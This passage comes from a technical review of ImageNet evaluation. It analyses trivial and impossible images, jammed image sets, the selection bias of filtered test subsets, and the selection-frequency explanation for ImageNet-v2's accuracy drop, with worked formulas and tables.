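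If the 11 models erred independently and all images were equally difficult, all 11 would be right on at most 1.7% of the images and all wrong on fewer than one image in the whole set (calculated for this report). In one passage, Meding and colleagues give the same percentages for images that "all except one" model got right or wrong. Under that looser definition, up to 10% of images would be trivial by chance, still far below the reported 46.0%.

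Some of this agreement arises because some classes are harder than others. About 60% of bird images are trivial and fewer than 5% are impossible, whereas 20% of images of implements, containers and miscellaneous objects are trivial and 10% are impossible. Meding and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial dataset of pure noise, where the classes differed only in the strength of the noise and some were much harder to tell apart than others. Uneven difficulty is therefore enough to produce the pattern, without any property specific to photographs.

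People can often tell the two groups apart. Nine observers saw pairs of images, one trivial and one impossible for the ResNet-18 variants, and chose the one they thought would be easier for a network. They were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The test left out the in-between images, so the figure does not measure how well people could sort the whole benchmark.

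A second experiment suggests what the observers may have noticed. Eight people described 300 images, 100 from each group. The networks' average accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main object and 37% on images without one. It was 61% on objects shown in a normal way and 34% on those shown very oddly.

### Shares for other and newer models

The shares depend on the models as well as the images. Adding a model can only shrink the trivial and impossible groups, because the new model may disagree with the others. The table includes the two networks that Zhang and colleagues compared in their study of natural jammers and the seven that Ozbulak and colleagues used to study transfer.

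| Models | All right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Zhang and colleagues) | 66.1% | 19.6% |
| Seven networks, including AlexNet (Ozbulak and colleagues) | 38% | – |
| 11 very different models (Meding and colleagues) | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| 13 ResNet-18 variants (Meding and colleagues) | 48.2% | 14.3% |
| 66 networks trained with ImageNet labels (*Hard or Mislabeled?*) | – | 3.8% |

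The share of trivial images can't exceed the accuracy of the weakest model in the group, and the share of impossible images can't exceed the error rate of the strongest. The most accurate classifiers in *Hard or Mislabeled?* are right on 88.6% of the validation images, so any group that includes one of them can have at most 11.4% impossible images. Three such models would all be right on at least 65.8% of the images, because their errors together cover at most 34.2%. A study that used only strong recent models would therefore find more trivial images and probably fewer impossible ones than Meding and colleagues did.

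The 3.8% in the last row is 1,892 images. They remain hard for 36 held-out models, which average 7% accuracy on them, compared with 79% on the whole validation set. The held-out models include versions of CLIP and networks pretrained on up to billions of images.

But most of these images are impossible because their labels are wrong. A complete relabelling by people showed that 61% of those with a settled annotation were mislabelled. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. In only 11%, the picture showed a single object, its label was correct, and no model named any class in the picture.

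This conflicts with Meding and colleagues' claim that label errors explain only a small part of the impossible group. They relied on an automatic tool to find those errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports wrong labels on 42% of a group of the same size, the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 networks get wrong.

Figures in Meding and colleagues' appendix support this. The tool flagged 5,440 images as possible errors, of which 2,643 were in-between images, so the other 2,797 must be trivial or impossible. The tool looks for labels that disagree with a network's predictions, so it would rarely flag a trivial image. If nearly all of the 2,797 are impossible, they make up almost half of all impossible images, although people who checked the flagged images did not confirm every error.

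Meding and colleagues are still right that label errors do not explain the whole group. For 444 of the 5,735 images, two separate relabellings found that the photograph shows only its labelled class. The held-out models average 44% accuracy on these images, and the best reaches 70%. Clear, correctly labelled images that most of the older networks misclassified are therefore difficult for newer models, but seldom impossible.

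### Agreement after removing both groups

Meding and colleagues suspected that the trivial and impossible images made networks look more alike than they were. They removed both groups from the validation set and recalculated error consistency without retraining the networks. Error consistency fell sharply, and was close to zero for many pairs of networks. They concluded that some networks do make independent decisions.

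Much of the fall is automatic, however. Two ResNet-18 variants that are each right on 69% of the images and have a κ of 0.7 would differ on about 6,400 images. Removing the two groups leaves all of these in place, because the two networks agree on every removed image. The 6,400 disagreements are then among 18,750 images instead of 50,000, so κ falls to about 0.31 although neither network has changed an answer. By similar arithmetic, a typical pair of the 11 different models, with a κ of 0.51 on the whole set, would have a κ of zero on the remaining images.

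Meding and colleagues reply that two networks could still agree on the remaining images. That is true, but the filter removes only images on which all the networks agree, so it lowers the agreement scores. With just two networks, they would disagree on every remaining image, and κ would be as low as possible however similar they were. A better test would choose the trivial and impossible images with one set of networks and compare a different set on the rest.

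Removing the groups also exaggerates differences in accuracy. Two models that differ by 10 percentage points on all the images differ by about 24 points on the in-between 42.5%. Klein and colleagues show that a gap in accuracy limits how high κ can be, so some pairs may score low because one model is better, even if the same images are difficult for both. Sampling error is a minor problem here, because more than 21,000 images remain. In other comparisons of vision models, Klein and colleagues found that many reported differences in κ were not statistically significant, but those tests had only a few hundred images per condition.

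The in-between images are still the right place to look for differences between networks, but the low scores don't show that two networks' decisions are independent in general.

### Four sets from two networks

Zhang and colleagues start instead from disagreement between two networks. They use the networks to sort unaltered images into four groups, and they name each group. Their main pair is a standard ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained with perturbations of $\ell_2$ norm at most 1.

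| Set | Standard network | Adversarially trained network | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Uninformative | Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 | 19.6% |

The names reflect how Zhang and colleagues explain the results. They think that the standard network uses non-robust features as a shortcut on the spurious images, that such features mislead it on the jammed ones, and that the uninformative images lack enough evidence for either network. But the sorting records only which network was right. *Hard or Mislabeled?* fits a curve that estimates the share of wrong labels from the share of images that a group of models gets wrong. Applied to the uninformative set, the curve gives an estimate of about 32% wrong labels (calculated here). Many of those images may therefore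 contain plenty of information about what they show but have the wrong label.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the sorting with 17 adversarially trained models across five architectures (network designs), comparing each with a standard network of the same architecture. The jammed set had between 1,569 and 2,639 images, or 3.1% to 5.3% of the validation set. The spurious set varied much more, from 3,803 to 10,497 images. The difference in size between the two sets equals the gap in accuracy between the two networks multiplied by the number of validation images. Training against larger attacks lowers ordinary accuracy, so it enlarges the spurious set.

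Zhang and colleagues take the steady size of the jammed set as evidence that jamming is general, but its size alone is not evidence that non-robust features mislead the standard network. Two ordinary networks can disagree on even more images. Two equally accurate ResNet-18 variants with a κ of 0.7 are each right on about 3,200 images that the other gets wrong (calculated), while the jammed sets for ResNet-18 contain only 1,867 to 2,639 images.

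### Overlap between jammed sets

If being jammed were a property of the photograph, different pairs of networks should produce nearly the same set of jammed images. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between sets by intersection over union (IoU), the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

The same measure shows how much the set of jammed images changed after a 2% crop. Of the 2,140 jammed images, 738 left the set, and 873 others entered. So 1,402 images were in the set both times and 3,013 were in it at least once, which gives an overlap of 0.465. Zhang and colleagues report 0.46, from a run with slightly different counts.

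| Jammed sets compared | Overlap (Zhang and colleagues) | Overlap by chance (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, trained against $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 1 and 4 | 0.40–0.47 | 0.02 |
| Different architectures | Typically below 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Before and after a 2% crop | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Before and after an 8% crop | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The chance figures assume that both sets are drawn at random from all 50,000 images. That is too low a baseline for the first row, because both jammed sets come from the errors of the same standard network. For ResNet-50, two random draws from those 11,927 errors would overlap by 0.09, and the measured overlap is still more than four times as high.

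The overlap of 0.15 across architectures is low, but well above chance. For sets the size of ResNet-18's and ResNet-50's, it means about 620 shared images, compared with about 113 expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that which images are jammed depends strongly on the model and its training. Their results support this, but don't show how much of the dependence comes from the architecture, because comparisons within an architecture change only the adversarially trained network, while those between architectures also change the standard one. Retraining both networks from new random starts, with the architecture unchanged, would provide the missing baseline.

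Cropping 2% from the edges changes the jammed set about as much as replacing the adversarially trained network with one trained against a different budget, which suggests that the sets are unstable. The overlap falls from 1 to 0.46 after a 2% crop, but only from 0.46 to 0.35 as the crop grows to 8%.

### Redistribution or borderline images

Zhang and colleagues interpret this turnover as a sign that vulnerability is "redistributed rather than eliminated". In their account, when a small change stops non-robust features from misleading the network on one image, new failures appear elsewhere.

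This describes the counts accurately but is misleading as an account of the mechanism. The network classifies each image separately, so cropping one photograph cannot make it fail on another. Something else explains why about as many images enter the set as leave it.

A simpler explanation is that some images lie near a network's decision boundary, which separates the images it assigns to one class from those it assigns to another, so a small change can move them across it. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,100 images are always jammed and another 3,500 are close enough to a boundary that each has a 30% chance of being jammed on any version of the photograph. The jammed set would then contain about 2,150 images. On a slightly different crop, an average of 735 would leave the set and 735 others would enter. The set stays about the same size because the probabilities stay the same, without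 any failure moving from one image to another.

Both networks' accuracies also limit how much the set sizes can change. The spurious set has 2,862 more images than the jammed set before the crop and 2,904 more after it, so the accuracy gap between the two networks hardly changes, from 5.7 to 5.8 points. This is unsurprising because a 2% crop leaves almost all of the object visible.

Meding and colleagues observed similar turnover without changing the images. As their base ResNet-18 trained, an average of 12.37% of its results, or 6,184 images, switched between right and wrong from one epoch to the next. Yet between epochs 89 and 90, the total number it classified correctly rose by only 14. The average includes the early epochs, when the network was changing fastest, so turnover near the end was probably lower, but many individual results often change while the total stays steady.

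Zhang and colleagues argue that the standard network is often confident in its errors on jammed images, which would count against the borderline explanation. For the main ResNet-50 pair, the standard network gives its chosen class an average probability of 0.52 on the jammed images, higher than the adversarially trained network's 0.46 but lower than its own 0.66 on the spurious images. An average doesn't show the spread, and the standard network is surely confident in some of its errors on jammed images. Zhang and colleagues could test the borderline explanation directly by checking whether the 738 images that left the set were those the standard network had got wrong most narrowly.

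They limit their claim to the mild changes they tested. They also found similar turnover after light blurring and on six other datasets, so the pattern is common, which both explanations predict.

### A set that starts at zero

The evidence for non-robust features comes mainly from blurring. Zhang and colleagues treat an image as a sum of waves, in which coarse waves carry the broad shapes and fine waves, or high frequencies, carry the detail. They blurred each set with a low-pass filter, which removes all waves finer than a chosen cutoff, and tested the standard network again.

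Removing detail finer than about 4.5 pixels (a cutoff of 50 waves across the image) raised accuracy on the jammed images from 0% to 31.8% and lowered it on the common images from 100% to 85.1%. Accuracy on the spurious images fell from 100% to 23.7%, but this test used a stricter cutoff of 30 waves. Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that fine detail misleads the network on the jammed images and helps it on the spurious ones.

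The standard network starts at 0% accuracy on the jammed images, as ResNet-50 does on ImageNet-A, so its accuracy there can only stay the same or rise. Its accuracy on the common and spurious images starts at 100% and can only stay there or fall. Even a change unrelated to high frequencies would probably raise accuracy on the jammed images, since some of them are close to a decision boundary.

The crop gives a rough idea of how large that rise could be. If all 738 images that left the jammed set after a 2% crop did so because the standard network began to classify them correctly, it recovered 34% of the set. Some probably left because the adversarially trained network began to get them wrong, so 34% is an upper limit. The rise after blurring is similar in size to this limit. Zhang and colleagues also report that accuracy recovers when they paint over a 2% border instead of cropping it. This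 leaves the fine detail in the rest of the photograph untouched, so some recovery is possible without removing that detail.

They explain both effects by "spectral-spatial locking". In their view, high frequencies mislead the network only when they line up exactly with the shapes in the image, so blurring or shifting the image can stop this. This may be true, but it predicts much the same results as the borderline explanation, in which almost any small change will correct some errors.

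A second standard ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, would provide a good control. Zhang and colleagues could collect the images that this network gets right and the original standard network gets wrong. The original network's accuracy on these images would also start at zero, but selecting them would not involve an adversarially trained network. They should match the jammed images in how narrowly the original network missed the correct class. If blurring also raised the original network's accuracy on this control set to about 32%, the rise on jammed images would be ordinary recovery. If accuracy on the control set rose to only 15%, the other 17 points would be evidence for the claimed effect.

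The spurious images provide better evidence that fine detail matters. The standard network's accuracy on them could only fall, but it fell by 76 points once the fine detail was gone, more than random movement around a decision boundary would easily produce. The adversarially trained network had failed on all of these images. Together, these results suggest that the standard network needed the fine detail to classify them correctly. However, a cutoff of 30 is severe, and a fair comparison would need the accuracy on the common images at the same cutoff.

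### Moving high frequencies between images

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the high frequencies of a jammed image can mislead the network in another photograph. In this frequency-grafting test, they combined the coarse waves of a common image with the fine waves of a jammed one:

$$x_{\text{hybrid}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M_r\odot\mathcal{F}(x_c)+(1-M_r)\odot\mathcal{F}(x_j)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ breaks an image into waves, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ reverses this, and the mask $M_r$ keeps only the waves with frequencies up to the cutoff $r$, which is again 50. The broad shapes come from the common image $x_c$, and the fine detail comes from the jammed image $x_j$.

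If the fine detail of a jammed image were enough on its own to produce the wrong class, the hybrid should often receive that class too. This happened in only 0.17% of random pairings. The result rules out the idea that jammed images contain a pattern that misleads the network wherever it appears, as some artificial perturbations do. It also supports the view that errors arise from the whole image.

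But it does not establish locking. An image misclassified only because it is close to a boundary would also fail to pass its error to another image, especially a common one that the network classifies by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues report that reassembling a jammed image from its own coarse and fine waves preserves the network's answer 99.9% of the time. This confirms that the procedure works, but the test cannot serve as a control for mixing two images because the reassembled image is essentially the original photograph.

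Two further grafts would be more informative. The first would take the fine waves from correctly classified images, to measure how often fine waves transfer an image's class in general. If that also happened about 0.2% of the time, the low rate would not be specific to jammed images. The second would keep the coarse waves of a jammed image and replace its fine waves with those of another photograph. If locking occurs, the network should often recover the correct class, unless the new fine waves cause errors.

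### Image or image and model

Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that being jammed is a property of the image alone, while Meding and colleagues emphasise how strongly images determine networks' errors. The two findings are compatible because they concern different images. An image is jammed for a pair of networks only if one network is right and the other is wrong, so trivial and impossible images are never jammed for any pair of the networks that define those groups. The jammed set therefore contains only images whose outcome depends on the network, and low overlap between such sets is expected.

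Across the whole benchmark, Zhang and colleagues' two ResNet-50s have an error consistency of 0.64 (calculated from the counts), close to the 0.7 that Meding and colleagues found among ResNet-18 variants. If the two ResNet-50s' errors were independent, the jammed set would have about 8,400 images instead of 2,140. A reader of the same study could therefore conclude that difficulty is mostly shared when looking at all 50,000 images, or mostly specific to a network when looking only at a small set of disagreements.

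Both studies sort images by how networks classify them without an attack, so neither directly shows what determines resistance to attack. The best evidence on that point is still Pestana and colleagues' finding that about half of the robustness of their selected photographs remained on held-out networks. Ozbulak and colleagues likewise found, using fragile images, that noise on one network partly predicts attacks on others. Both the photograph and the network matter in each case. For an image near a decision boundary, the training run and even the edge of the photograph can change the result, so calling it robust or jammed is incomplete without naming the networks and the exact version of the image.

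## When a subset's result holds for the full distribution

A score on a filtered subset holds for the full pool of candidate images if the filter's choices are unrelated to the model's results. Otherwise, a short calculation gives the size of the error.

Let $s(x)$ be the selection function, the probability that the filter keeps image $x$, and let $r(x)$ be a model's score on that image. For accuracy, $r(x)$ is one or zero. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all $N$ candidate images, the model's full score is $\mathbb{E}[r]$. The filter keeps about $N\,\mathbb{E}[s]$ images, and the model's scores on them add up to about $N\,\mathbb{E}[sr]$. Dividing the total score by the number of images gives the subset score, and subtracting the full score gives the bias:

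$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[sr]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}-\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[sr]-\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)}{\mathbb{E}[s]}.$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)$, is positive if the filter tends to keep images on which the model does better than its average, and negative if it tends to keep images on which the model does worse. It is zero for a random sample, because $s$ is the same for every image, and for a filter that depends only on something unrelated to the model's performance, such as the file name. The denominator, $\mathbb{E}[s]$, is the retention rate, so the same covariance causes a larger bias when the filter keeps fewer images.

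For a filter that simply keeps or rejects each image, the bias also equals

$$\rho\,\sigma_r\sqrt{\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[s]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the subset and the model's score, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose a model is right on half of the images, so that $\sigma_r$ is 0.5, and the correlation is only 0.05. A filter that keeps half of the images then shifts the score by 2.5 percentage points, while one that keeps 3.6% shifts it by 13 points. The number of images does not appear in the formula, so a larger pool does not reduce the bias.

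Because $r$ belongs to a particular model, the same subset can be fair to one model and unfair to another.

### A test set with too many robust images

The photographs that Pestana and colleagues collected show how large the bias can be. Of those that all three selecting networks labelled correctly, only 3.6% were robust at an ε of 0.01. At that budget, VGG-16's ARD score (the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged) is 0.51 on a sample of the robust photographs and 0.03 on a sample of the others. If a test set contains a share $p$ of robust photographs, VGG-16 should score

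$$0.51\,p+0.03\,(1-p)=0.03+0.48\,p.$$

| Share of robust photographs | VGG-16's ARD score (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 |
| 3.6% (as in the pool) | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.51 |

The covariance formula gives the same result. On the robust photographs alone, the covariance is 0.0167 and the retention rate is 0.036, so the bias is 0.0167 / 0.036 ≈ 0.46, which is the difference between 0.51 and 0.05.

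Undefended VGG-16 therefore looks more than five times as resistant on a half-robust test set as it does on the pool. With the ResUpNet defence, VGG-16 keeps its original prediction on 16% to 27% of the non-robust photographs and about two thirds of the robust ones. The defended network would thus score between 0.18 and 0.28 on a test set with the pool's 3.6% of robust photographs. A reader comparing two papers could mistake an undefended network tested on the half-robust set for a defended one.

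The proportion of robust photographs also affects comparisons between networks. ResNet-50, one of the models used to select the robust photographs, scores 1.00 on them and 0.04 on the others. It would lead VGG-16 by about 3 points at the pool's own proportion and by 25 points on the half-robust set.

### ImageNet-v2 and selection frequency

People can introduce the same bias when they choose the images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set to check whether years of tuning on the same validation images had produced models that did well only on those images. They collected new Flickr photographs with upload dates similar to the originals' and copied the original instructions for annotators.

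The annotators worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each saw a grid of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who ticked it. If eight of ten annotators tick a photograph for "goldfish", its measured selection frequency is 0.8. A low frequency usually means the object is hard to recognise or the label is wrong.

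Recht and colleagues made three test sets of 10,000 images each from the same Flickr pool. The first, now known as ImageNet-v2, matched the selection frequencies of the original validation images in each class. The second sampled images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the third took the ten images with the highest selection frequency in each class. The team checked all three sets by hand and removed images with wrong labels.

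| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Matched frequency (ImageNet-v2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The selection rule alone produces the 14-point range, which is about as large as the range between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and similar models. Images that more annotators recognised were also easier for the networks, so selection and accuracy covaried positively.

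The fall on the matched set was harder to explain. The original images had an average frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the new ones should have been at least as easy. Recht and colleagues ruled out chance, because the sampling error for 10,000 images is at most about one point. They thought excessive tuning was unlikely, because it would have made newer models lose more accuracy than older ones, but the newer models lost slightly less. Their leading explanation was an unidentified difference between the old and new images.

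### Matching on a noisy estimate

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of that difference to the matching. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible annotators who would select it, but Recht and colleagues could only estimate this share from about ten annotators per image.

Suppose half the images in a pool have a true frequency of 0.6 and the other half 0.8. The probability that exactly eight of ten annotators accept an image is

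$$\binom{10}{8}0.6^8\,0.4^2=0.121 \quad\text{or}\quad \binom{10}{8}0.8^8\,0.2^2=0.302,$$

depending on the image's true frequency. Among the images that eight of ten annotators accept, a share of 0.302/(0.121 + 0.302), or 71%, therefore have a true frequency of 0.8. The other 29% have a true frequency of 0.6 and were lucky. The average true frequency is about 0.74, although every one of these images has a measured frequency of 0.8. This is regression to the mean.

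The error matters because it differs between the old and new images. ImageNet's images had already been selected for quality, while the Flickr pool had not. Suppose 80% of the old images have a true frequency of 0.8, compared with 50% of the new ones.

| Measured result | Average true frequency, new images (arithmetic) | Average true frequency, old images (arithmetic) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
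| 4 of 5 accept | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.050 |
| 8 of 10 accept | 0.743 | 0.782 | 0.039 |
| 32 of 40 accept | 0.795 | 0.799 | 0.004 |

Old and new images with the same measured frequency therefore differ in quality, and using more annotators shrinks the difference. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and be wrongly matched to coins that always do. Flipping the matched coins another ten times would expose the mistake, which can't be detected from the first ten flips.

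They also derived a formula for a simple model in which the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With $n$ annotators per image, the frequencies in the matched dataset follow

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of the Flickr curve. The matched dataset is thus a blend of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 2, the values the team used for illustration, the pool's share of the blend is 44% with five annotators, 29% with ten and 9% with forty (arithmetic).

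### How much of the fall the bias explains

Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 annotators per image to measure the effect on the real images. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the ImageNet-v2 images 80.7%. In the earlier experiment, the ImageNet-v2 images had been two points ahead. All the frequencies rose, probably because the team screened annotators for reliability and showed them grids with more suitable images, but these changes affected both datasets alike.

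The annotations that Recht and colleagues had collected show the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with these annotations, the accuracy gap between ImageNet and the matched images was 14% with five annotators per image and 12% with ten. The gap was still shrinking at ten, so more annotators would probably have reduced it further. In another test, they matched images using five annotators and checked the result with held-out annotators. The matched images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 according to the annotators used for matching, but 0.69 according to the held-out annotators.

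"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" estimated how accurate models would be on ImageNet-v2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies (how often annotators say an image matches its label) as the original ImageNet images. It gave more weight to images with frequencies that were underrepresented in ImageNet-v2.

| Method | Accuracy gap left |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
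| Weights from the measured frequencies, 40 annotators | 5.7 points |
| Same weights with a jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
| Fitted model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The weights in the second row still rely on noisy frequencies, so some of the bias remains. The jackknife estimates this remaining bias by repeating the calculation with one annotator left out each time. The last method models the noise directly, and the team bases its main conclusion on it. They attribute 8.1 points of the 11.7-point fall (about 69%) to the bias and leave 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained.

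The interval covers random error but not the possibility that the fitted curves have the wrong shape. The jackknife relies on different assumptions and gives a similar answer, so a large error from the curves' shape is less likely. Engstrom and colleagues think the remaining gap may be smaller still, because they did not model differences between annotators, some of whom tick more images than others regardless of what the images show. Another possible cause of the gap is that two groups of annotators, years apart, accepted the original images, while only the later group had to accept the new ones.

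*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that ImageNet contains only images that earlier annotators mostly accepted, so a low score when an image is measured again is more likely to be an underestimate than a sign of a poor image.

### The reply from the ImageNet-v2 authors

Three of the four ImageNet-v2 authors have replied that even if selection frequency explains the fall in accuracy, models should still match people, who do about equally well on both sets. The evidence for human accuracy comes from *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which all four worked on. Five of that study's authors trained themselves on the 1,000 classes and labelled 1,000 images from each test set. An answer counted as correct if it matched any class the reviewers had judged to be in the picture.

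| | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| Best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Five people, average (arithmetic) | 95.2% | 94.6% | 0.5 |

With 1,000 images per set, each person's drop in accuracy is uncertain by about two points either way, so people may have lost a little accuracy, but they clearly lost less than the models. Prior exposure to the images does not explain this result. Three of the five people had reviewed the images more than six months earlier, but the two who had not seen them before lost less than one point each.

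This finding is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' analysis. Selection frequency records how often ordinary annotators tick an image while working through a large grid. The five authors took a median of 26 seconds per image and could consult 100 training pictures for each class, so they could recognise objects that a hurried annotator would miss. The ImageNet-v2 images can be harder for hurried annotators and networks without being harder for trained people. The covariance in the formula is close to zero for trained people and substantial for the models.

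The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how to interpret the numbers. Engstrom and colleagues show that most of the drop in accuracy came from the new images' lower true selection frequency, which Recht and colleagues had tried to match to the original's. That makes ImageNet-v2 a poor test of whether years of tuning had inflated ImageNet scores. The models' errors on the new images still count as failures, because people could identify those images.

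### Reweighting the images that remain

If a researcher knows $s(x)$ for every kept image, the bias is easy to correct. Each kept image receives a weight of $1/s(x)$, and the corrected score is

$$\hat r=\frac{\sum_{x\ \text{kept}} r(x)/s(x)}{\sum_{x\ \text{kept}} 1/s(x)}.$$

An image that had a one-in-ten chance of being kept counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for the similar images that the filter would typically have removed. On average, this weighting cancels the filter's effect, because $s(x)\cdot r(x)/s(x)=r(x)$.

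Suppose a researcher takes all 15,554 robust Flickr photographs and adds 15,554 of the other 418,783 at random. VGG-16 would score 0.27 on this set. Each robust photograph had a selection probability of 1 and gets a weight of 1, while each of the others had a probability of 0.037 and gets a weight of 26.9. The corrected score is

$$\frac{0.51\times 1+0.03\times 26.9}{1+26.9}=0.047,$$

which matches the pool's score. The drawback is that images with very small selection probabilities get very large weights. If one image stands for a thousand others, an unusual result on that image can distort the total.

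Reweighting fails where $s(x)$ is zero, because the subset contains no such images. ImageNet-A has this problem because its filter removed every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly. No weighting of the remaining photographs can show how another model would do on the removed ones.

The subset still sets limits on the full score. If the filter keeps a share $k$ of the images and a model scores $r_{\text{sub}}$ on them, its full score must be between

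$$k\,r_{\text{sub}} \quad\text{and}\quad k\,r_{\text{sub}}+(1-k),$$

depending on whether it gets all the missing images wrong or all of them right. Suppose a filter keeps 200 of 1,000 photographs and a held-out model scores 40% on them. Its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8% to 88%. Narrowing this range requires either results on some of the rejected images or an assumption about them.

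The weights also have to be correct. A researcher can record $s(x)$ for a filter with fixed rules, but has to estimate it for one based on human judgement. The difference between 5.7 and 3.6 points in the ImageNet-v2 analysis shows how much bias noisy weights can leave, even with 40 annotators per image.

### When a ranking survives the filter

A filter can change every model's score without changing which model is best. For example, suppose three hypothetical models are tested on a pool of images that is 80% plain and 20% cluttered. If a filter keeps every cluttered image and a random sixteenth of the plain ones, the resulting subset is 80% cluttered.

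| | Share of the pool | Share of the subset | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain images | 80% | 20% | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Cluttered images | 20% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| **Score on the pool** | | | 82% | 72% | 81% |
| **Score on the subset** | | | 58% | 48% | 69% |

Model A beats model B on both types of image, so it ranks higher whatever the mix. Model A beats model C only on plain images, so their order depends on the mix. A ranks higher when more than 75% of the images are plain, as in the pool, and C ranks higher otherwise, as in the subset.

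Applying the covariance formula to the difference between two models gives the general condition. The filter changes A's lead over C by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\,r_A-r_C)}{\mathbb{E}[s]}.$$

The ranking stays the same if the filter changes the lead by too little to cancel it. Here, A leads by 1 point on the pool, but the filter reduces that lead by 12 points, so A ends up 11 points behind. A bias that affects both models equally doesn't change the lead, so a subset can give the wrong accuracies but the right ranking.

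The table also relies on the filter selecting images at random within each type, which a filter that keeps only model A's errors would not do.

ImageNet-v2 is a good example of a subset that preserves rankings. Taori and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNet-v2 accuracy almost perfectly for 78 standard models, with an $r^2$ of 1.00. In the original ImageNet-v2 study, a few of the top models changed places, and the fourth-ranked model moved up to first. But the leading models differed by less than half a percentage point on ImageNet, so random error could easily have reordered them.

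Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. They assume that each image has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier $j$ a skill $s_j$ (not to be confused with the selection function), and that the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, classifier $j$ has an accuracy of

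$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

In this model, a more skilled classifier always has higher accuracy, so making the images harder changes the scores but not the ranking. This assumes that every classifier finds the same images difficult, so it would fail for classifiers like A and C above, which have different strengths. Recht and colleagues do not present the model as the true explanation.

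The gaps in accuracy between models may change even when their ranking does not. In the skill model, a shift in difficulty that lowers one classifier from 80% to 67% lowers another from 70% to 55%, so a 10-point lead grows to 12. On the real data, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.1 points on ImageNet-v2. Recht and colleagues took this as a sign that more accurate models are more robust, but a harder test set could produce the same pattern even if the models were equally robust. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for selection frequency, the slope was 1.01 ± 0.09, which is consistent with no difference in robustness.

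To show why comparisons of robustness should take ordinary accuracy into account, Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The model that scores 76% is more accurate on the new images, but it also loses far more. They therefore define effective robustness as

$$\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

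where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are a model's accuracies on the ordinary and new test sets, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new set that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy typically reach. Because $\beta$ comes from models tested on the same new images, it absorbs much of the bias that a filter imposes on all of them. It does not remove a bias against one particular model.

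### Three claims a subset might support

Shankar and colleagues also found 27 images that all 72 of their models misclassified. For 25 of them, at least one of the five people gave a correct answer. Suppose a researcher published only these 27 images as a new benchmark.

The benchmark would support the claim that models can fail on images a person recognises. One clear, correctly labelled photograph that a model gets wrong is enough to show this, however the researcher found it. The filter helps, because failures that all the models share would be hard to find by browsing.

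The 27 images alone cannot show how common the failures are, because they would look the same whether they came from 2,000 images or 2 million. In the original study, they came from 2,000 images selected without regard to the models' answers, so every model failed on about 1.4% of such images. That rate applies only to photographs that had passed ImageNet's human filter.

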